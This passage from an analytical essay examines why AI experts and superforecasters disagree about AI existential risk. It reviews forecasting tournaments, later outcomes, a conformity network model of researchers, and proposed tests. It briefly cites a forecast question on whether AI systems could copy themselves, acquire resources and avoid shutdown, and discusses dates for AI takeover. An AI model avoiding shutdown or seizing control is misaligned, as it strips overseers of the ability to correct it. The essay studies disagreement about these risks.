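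Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two sides debated on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the pair had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4 per cent) was still higher than the highest among the sceptics (2 per cent).

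Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

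### Why the arguments changed so little

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups kept disagreeing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the groups gave similar lists. For example, both included the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of separate things that would have to go wrong among the sceptics' best arguments. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Karger doubts that the groups would have agreed even if they had spent 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100.

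This counts against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people share new data, because neither side had private results to share and they mostly argued about how to interpret public facts.

Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning help much in forecasting. The concerned group started from the observation that newly arrived, more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

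The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of the risk by 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88 per cent in the concerned group and 90 per cent among the sceptics. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics evidently expect a long delay between AI becoming very capable and AI taking over.

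The two groups felt some distrust, but probably not enough to ignore each other completely. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Moderators had to step in a few times when discussions became combative. One sceptic complained that the "risk-concerned team" spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". That comes close to calling the concerned group a clique, and it gave this sceptic a reason to discount whatever the group agreed on.

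The switching rule suggests what conformity would have done. Each participant had ten people on their own side and eleven on the other. If they had wanted to match everyone in the project equally, these pressures would almost have cancelled, leaving them free to follow the evidence. Their estimates stayed far apart, so if conformity was responsible, they must have cared mainly about matching their own side, or the colleagues they worked with outside the project. (This is an inference from the model, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not test.)

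Participants expected their peers to influence them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk in the coming years. Rosenberg and colleagues think this influence would probably come from trust in peers' reasoning rather than a desire to fit in, but they leave it to future work to separate the two motives.

The organisers' choice of participants made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months arguing in the tournament and had still put the risk below 1 per cent, so the organisers had in effect picked people whom these arguments don't persuade. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, not AI researchers, so the project provides little evidence about whether two camps of AI researchers could persuade each other.

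About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some of the disagreement between the groups may therefore reflect which communities people belong to, not only their expertise.

### What evidence would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might explain the disagreement, and most of those answers would be known by 2030. They turned the most promising ideas into 33 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely a yes was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the answer was yes.

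One of the best questions was whether tests by METR or a similar organisation would show, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points.

Sceptics cannot expect to change their estimates much, because those estimates are so low. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of holding a 1 per cent estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent.

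There is a second limit, which follows from the rules of probability. Let c be the probability someone gives to the answer being yes. Her present estimate of the risk must equal:

c × (her estimate if the answer is yes) + (1 − c) × (her estimate if the answer is no)

Learning the answer to a question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they first assign different probabilities, c, to that answer. If they give the same c, the gap between them will, on average, be at least as large after they learn the answer.

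Suppose a concerned researcher puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. Her estimate will rise to 40 per cent if they do and fall to 15 per cent if they don't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and the chance of such a finding at 1 per cent. The finding would raise his estimate to 1 per cent. The sceptic's numbers are close to those Karger gives for the sceptical group, but the researcher's are invented. If testers find nothing, the gap falls from about 25 to about 15 percentage points, almost entirely because her estimate falls. If they do find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, but the gap widens to 39 points because hers rises by 15.

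The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned group tended to be about progress in alignment research, while those most informative to the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either group, although people often expect it to settle the argument.

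### How events have treated the forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
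|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. That is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. However, the four results are not independent, because faster progress in general would make all of them more likely.

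Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

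These results gave neither side much reason to change its mind about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Karger had expected that the early results might not settle much, because people who disagreed about the risk had often made similar short-term forecasts. This can happen because exponential growth can look much like no growth at first.

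#### The repeated panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also been surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

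Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in April and May 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Most individuals (74 per cent) stayed within one level of their first answer.

The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts. In the 2026 survey, their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The two surveys defined the technology differently, so the dates aren't comparable across surveys, but the order of the two groups reversed.

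AI progress was already catching up with the new forecasts too. The panel predicted how long a software task an AI system would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

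Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on the size and speed of AI's effects as AI has advanced faster than they expected. These advances may have narrowed the disagreement when months of debate had not, although the panel and the tournament had different participants and asked different questions.

But someone can expect AI to matter enormously without expecting a catastrophe. The institute's example of a level 9 technology is agriculture. On the panel, 70 per cent of the superforecasters and 58 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the adversarial collaboration, progress in capabilities explained little of the disagreement about catastrophe, so that disagreement could easily have remained after the panel converged.

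## Whether the model fits disagreement about AI risk

The conformity model needs two actions, repeated results from each, evidence that some people don't see, and pressure to act like one's colleagues. Nobody has published an application of it to AI researchers, so judging how well they meet these conditions relies largely on inference.

### What the two actions could be

Because the model describes what people do and p(doom) is about what they expect to happen, we first need to find a choice that could divide AI researchers into groups. One candidate is how they try to make AI safe, such as by testing how a system behaves or studying what happens inside it. Another is whether they build the most capable systems or hold back.

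| In the model | Choosing a safety approach | Choosing whether to build |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions | Testing behaviour, or studying the system's internals | Building frontier systems, or holding back |
| One trial | One experiment | One new system, or one decision not to build it |
| A success | The method finds a flaw that researchers had planted | People get the benefits without a disaster |
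| Repeated results | Yes, many each year | For everyday benefits and harms, but not for a global catastrophe |
| Success rate independent of what others do | Mostly | No |

The choice of safety approach fits the model fairly well. Researchers run experiments, show colleagues the results, and learn little about a method that nobody uses. But they have far more options than the model's two methods. Zollman describes a separate family of models for such cases, called landscape search, in which agents look for the best of hundreds or thousands of options. Methods also improve as people work on them, whereas success rates in the model are fixed. A group that has spent five years on one method may be right to stay with it because its members have become good at it, and an outsider could mistake their persistence for conformity.

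The choice of whether to build is closer to the public argument about AI risk, but it fits the model badly. A company that holds back while its rivals continue gains little safety, so the value of holding back depends on what the rivals do, even for someone who doesn't care about fitting in. Most researchers also decide only whether to work at a company, not whether it builds, and a high p(doom) could lead one person to join a company to make it safer and another to stay away.

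### Why p(doom) is not a success rate

Researchers can't learn the risk of a global catastrophe from a record of past successes and failures, because no such record exists. If each new generation of AI systems had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, twenty generations would still pass safely 82 per cent of the time, so twenty safe generations are weak evidence that the risk is zero. Someone who initially thought a 1 per cent risk and no risk equally likely would, after twenty safe generations, still give the 1 per cent risk a probability of about 45 per cent. Later systems may also be more dangerous than earlier ones.

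People therefore base their estimates on arguments about how AI works and how it will develop. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root of each disagreement. About 40 per cent of the roots were causal claims, 26 per cent were forecasts and 11 per cent were values. Claims about present facts made up 39 per cent of the guests' premises but only 19 per cent of the roots.

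Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. Researchers can collect evidence on the first question as AI develops. On the second, they can study small failures, but not the global failures that matter most.

This analysis covers only what people said in public, and many of the guests were not AI researchers. It also compares people who never spoke to each other, and talking might have resolved some of their disagreements. Still, it suggests how conformity could affect p(doom) indirectly. A group's choice of research method determines which evidence its members see, and that evidence shapes their beliefs about whether people can control AI.

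### Who sees which evidence

Most academic safety research is public. In the model, when evidence is public, the two camps differ only in what they do. Conformity could then explain why researchers work on different things, but not why their private estimates of the risk differ, unless some of the evidence doesn't reach some of them.

The most likely gap is between AI companies and everyone else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI might soon take over AI research and speed up its own development. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference largely to seeing progress firsthand.

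Many of the interviewees expected companies to keep their best systems for AI research to themselves. Field and colleagues report 17 of 25 in their abstract, but in their detailed results they report half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer.

If company results stay secret, academics are in the position of the bridge agent's colleagues, who never see the evidence for B. In the model, the evidence stops at the bridge agent because she wants to fit in, but a company researcher with academic friends may keep quiet because she signed a confidentiality agreement. Her friends would then remain sceptical even if k were zero. It is also not certain that the company staff are right. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors.

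Publishing research has no effect if nobody reads it, and most AI ethics papers never refer to safety research. Even if researchers read each other's work, they may still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michelini, Osorio and colleagues in which a community can polarise because its members initially disagree about how much a given result proves.

### Conforming in what people say

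The model's agents conform in what they do but report their results honestly. Researchers may instead choose their work freely and adjust what they say about catastrophe to suit the people around them.

Field and colleagues found some signs of pressure on what researchers say. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI improving itself. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought they also risked losing funding. These are only a few remarks, and they are about rapid AI progress, not catastrophe. But they suggest that pressure differs between companies and universities, as it would have to if conformity keeps the two groups' views different.

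Interviewees also tended to say their colleagues shared their views. Sorting could explain this just as well as conformity, and some company researchers said "deep believers" often leave academia for companies.

If researchers conform only in what they say, evidence keeps spreading. Someone who privately favours B still tries it, her colleagues see the results, and everyone's beliefs converge as in the basic model, even though their public estimates stay apart.

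But public estimates can do harm if people treat them as evidence. Seier and colleagues suggest that conformity may have made their simulated social media networks less accurate because agents with no private clue guessed immediately instead of waiting.

### Two groups of safety researchers

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how conformity and reading interact. Suppose two groups of eight researchers plant hidden flaws in AI systems and then try to find them. The first group tests behaviour (action A), which finds 50 per cent of the flaws. The second studies the systems' internals (action B), which finds 55 per cent. Early luck led each group to its method, and the first group wrongly thinks B finds only 48 per cent. One member of each group is in touch with one member of the other.

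The first group's bridge agent has seven colleagues using A and one contact using B, a surplus of six. By the switching rule, the pressure on her to use A is 12k, which is below B's true advantage of 0.05 when k = 0.002 (0.024) and above it when k = 0.01 (0.12). Her colleagues each have seven neighbours using A and none using B, so the pressure on each of them is 14k.

| Who reads the other group's results | Weak conformity (k = 0.002) | Strong conformity (k = 0.01) |
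|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Each group keeps its own method and thinks it is better | The same |
| Only the bridge agents | The first group's bridge agent switches to B, and her colleagues follow once they have seen enough of her results | Each group keeps its own method, and in the first group only the bridge agent knows that B is better |
| Everyone | Everyone ends up using B | The first group keeps using A although all its members know that B is better |

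The outcomes are the same without conformity as with weak conformity. Conformity therefore matters in this example only if somebody reads the other group's results; otherwise, the split lasts whatever the value of k.

To see how this affects p(doom), suppose everyone thinks a powerful AI system has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and that such a flaw will cause a catastrophe unless the best available method finds it. With strong conformity, and with only the bridge agents reading, most of the first group think the best method misses half of all flaws, so they put the risk at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The second group thinks the method misses 45 per cent, which puts the risk at 0.2 × 0.45, or 9 per cent.

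A permanent split over methods has produced a gap of one percentage point, but estimates at the February 2026 meeting on existential risk ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. For the gap to be much larger, either the groups would have to disagree about something else, such as how likely a dangerous flaw is, or B would have to be far better than A. If B were far better, conformity would have to be much stronger to keep the first group from switching.

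### When people change jobs and AI changes

The model's agents never leave, and their network never changes. Researchers move between employers, and newcomers join the field every year.

Suppose that, at k = 0.01, people from the second group take over some of the first group's eight jobs. Someone who knows both success rates uses B only if her neighbours using A outnumber those using B by two or fewer. A single newcomer has seven colleagues using A, so she conforms unless she still wants to match at least five former colleagues. If three newcomers arrive together, each has five colleagues using A and two using B, so she keeps using B if she still wants to match at least one former colleague. The five original members then see B's results in every round. Each has four colleagues using A and three using B, so they switch once they have learned that B is better.

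A few people who move together can therefore end a split, as long as they disagree with their new colleagues. If people mostly join employers they already agree with, as the remark about "deep believers" suggests, their moves won't have this effect. Field and colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, who had mixed views on how clear the path to automated AI research was. One might expect this of people who had known both sides, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

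New AI systems can also change how well a method works. At k = 0.01, the first group's bridge agent switches when she thinks B is better by more than 0.12. Suppose she has seen 1,000 trials in which B found 55 per cent of flaws, and B then starts finding 80 per cent. Because the model's agents give old and new results equal weight, she needs about 390 more trials before her estimate passes 62 per cent.

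Hallgren and colleagues found a similar delay when they changed the evidence partway through a simulation of the phlogiston dispute. Their agents had come to favour phlogiston, and they went through a period of uncertainty before favouring oxygen because the new observations had to outweigh the accumulated support for phlogiston. AI researchers are probably quicker to change their minds, since they know that results from old systems may not apply to new ones. Conformity could have kept them divided through years of rapid AI progress only if it had withstood many such changes in the evidence.

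### What a "how-possibly" result can establish

The conformity result is a how-possibly explanation, which means it shows that conformity could cause a split. It doesn't show that conformity caused any particular split, as a how-actually explanation would. Weatherall and O'Connor think such models can still guide further research into conformity among scientists.

Showing that something is possible may still tell us very little. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, quote a deliberately absurd model by the economist Paul Pfleiderer. It leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, job loss and every other drawback of alcohol, so it implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. This conclusion follows from the assumptions but is useless for understanding real drinking. A model that changes too many things at once has the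 same problem, because we can't tell what any one of them would do in real life.

Their main example is stomach ulcers. In the 1950s a large study wrongly reported that the human stomach contained no bacteria, and for about 30 years researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Zollman used the bandit model to suggest that medicine might have done better if fewer people had heard about the study. Because the Zollman effect occurs only under narrow conditions, Frey and Šešelja argue that we can't apply it to a real case without showing that the case meets those conditions.

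Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, calls a how-possibly explanation "epistemically opaque" if we may not know under what conditions it would hold, or whether a real case meets them. The conformity model is partly opaque in this sense, because we know it needs cliques and a large enough k, but not whether AI researchers have either.

Other philosophers are less strict about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman compare such models to thought experiments, which can show without any data that something is possible. In *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, Michelini and Šešelja (2026) argue that the right standard depends on whether a model is meant to explore, explain or predict.

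By that standard, the conformity model succeeds as a counterexample. It refutes the claim that a lasting split among scientists must mean that someone is dishonest or reasons badly about evidence. To explain the actual disagreement about AI risk, it would have to pass three kinds of check that Šešelja describes:

- **Process.** Do AI researchers really choose their work partly to match their colleagues?
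- **Inputs.** What are the sizes of their groups, the links between them and the value of k?
- **Outputs.** With those inputs, does the model reproduce the disagreement that surveys find, and its history?

Nobody has done any of these checks for AI researchers, and Zollman acknowledges that many large-scale predictions of network models in general remain untested.

### How far the result carries over

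The best case for applying the model starts with the evidence about AI risk, which is scarce and hard to interpret. In the simulations, splits were more common when evidence was poor. Some of the evidence also stays inside companies, and company researchers and academics describe different norms about what people can say. A mistaken p(doom) does its holder little harm in the short run, much like the false beliefs about climate change that Weatherall and O'Connor mention, so researchers have little personal reason to break with their peers.

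The strongest objection to the model is that it explains how groups can keep acting differently rather than why their estimates of the risk differ. People who take the same action can have very different estimates, and a split over methods need not change those estimates much. The disagreement also has simpler possible explanations. Debates between forecasters suggest that different starting assumptions and a lack of decisive evidence could be enough to produce it.

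The groups also have more than one link between them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is weak evidence against cliques, because coauthors may already agree. Prominent researchers may also feel less pressure to conform than their junior colleagues.

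The case against the model fitting disagreement about p(doom) seems stronger than the case for it. The model fits researchers' choice of safety approach well enough that it is worth measuring how much they conform.

### Observations that could settle it

Weatherall and O'Connor note that different causes of lasting disagreement call for almost entirely different remedies, so finding the right explanation matters in practice. Publishing more results would help if the cause is secrecy, but if the cause is strong conformity, it might only replace differences in what researchers believe with differences in how they act.

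One test is to ask researchers for their p(doom) and randomly decide whether their colleagues will see each answer with a name attached. If people conform in what they say, the named answers should be closer to the group's usual view. The study would need to compare individual answers, because the average could hide this effect. If one person in eight says 10 per cent under her name and 30 per cent anonymously, the group's mean is only 2.5 percentage points higher when answers are anonymous, and its median may not change at all.

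A survey of new recruits would reveal more if it also followed them to their next employer. If unpublished evidence had persuaded them, their private estimates should stay changed after they left. If they had only been conforming, their public statements should change again to suit their new colleagues.

Co-authorship records could help find bridge agents between two groups that favour different methods. An interviewer could ask them, in confidence, which method they think gives better results and which they would use if nobody at work would know. The conformity model predicts that some will prefer the other group's method but keep using their own group's. If they instead distrust the other group, they should prefer their own group's method even in private.

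The same interview could give a rough estimate of k. The interviewer would ask how much better the other method would have to be before the researcher switched, and then ask again, supposing that one, two or three colleagues had already switched. Under the switching rule, each colleague who switches lowers the required advantage by 4k, which is four percentage points at k = 0.01. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but answers that didn't depend on the number of colleagues who had switched would be evidence that k is close to zero.
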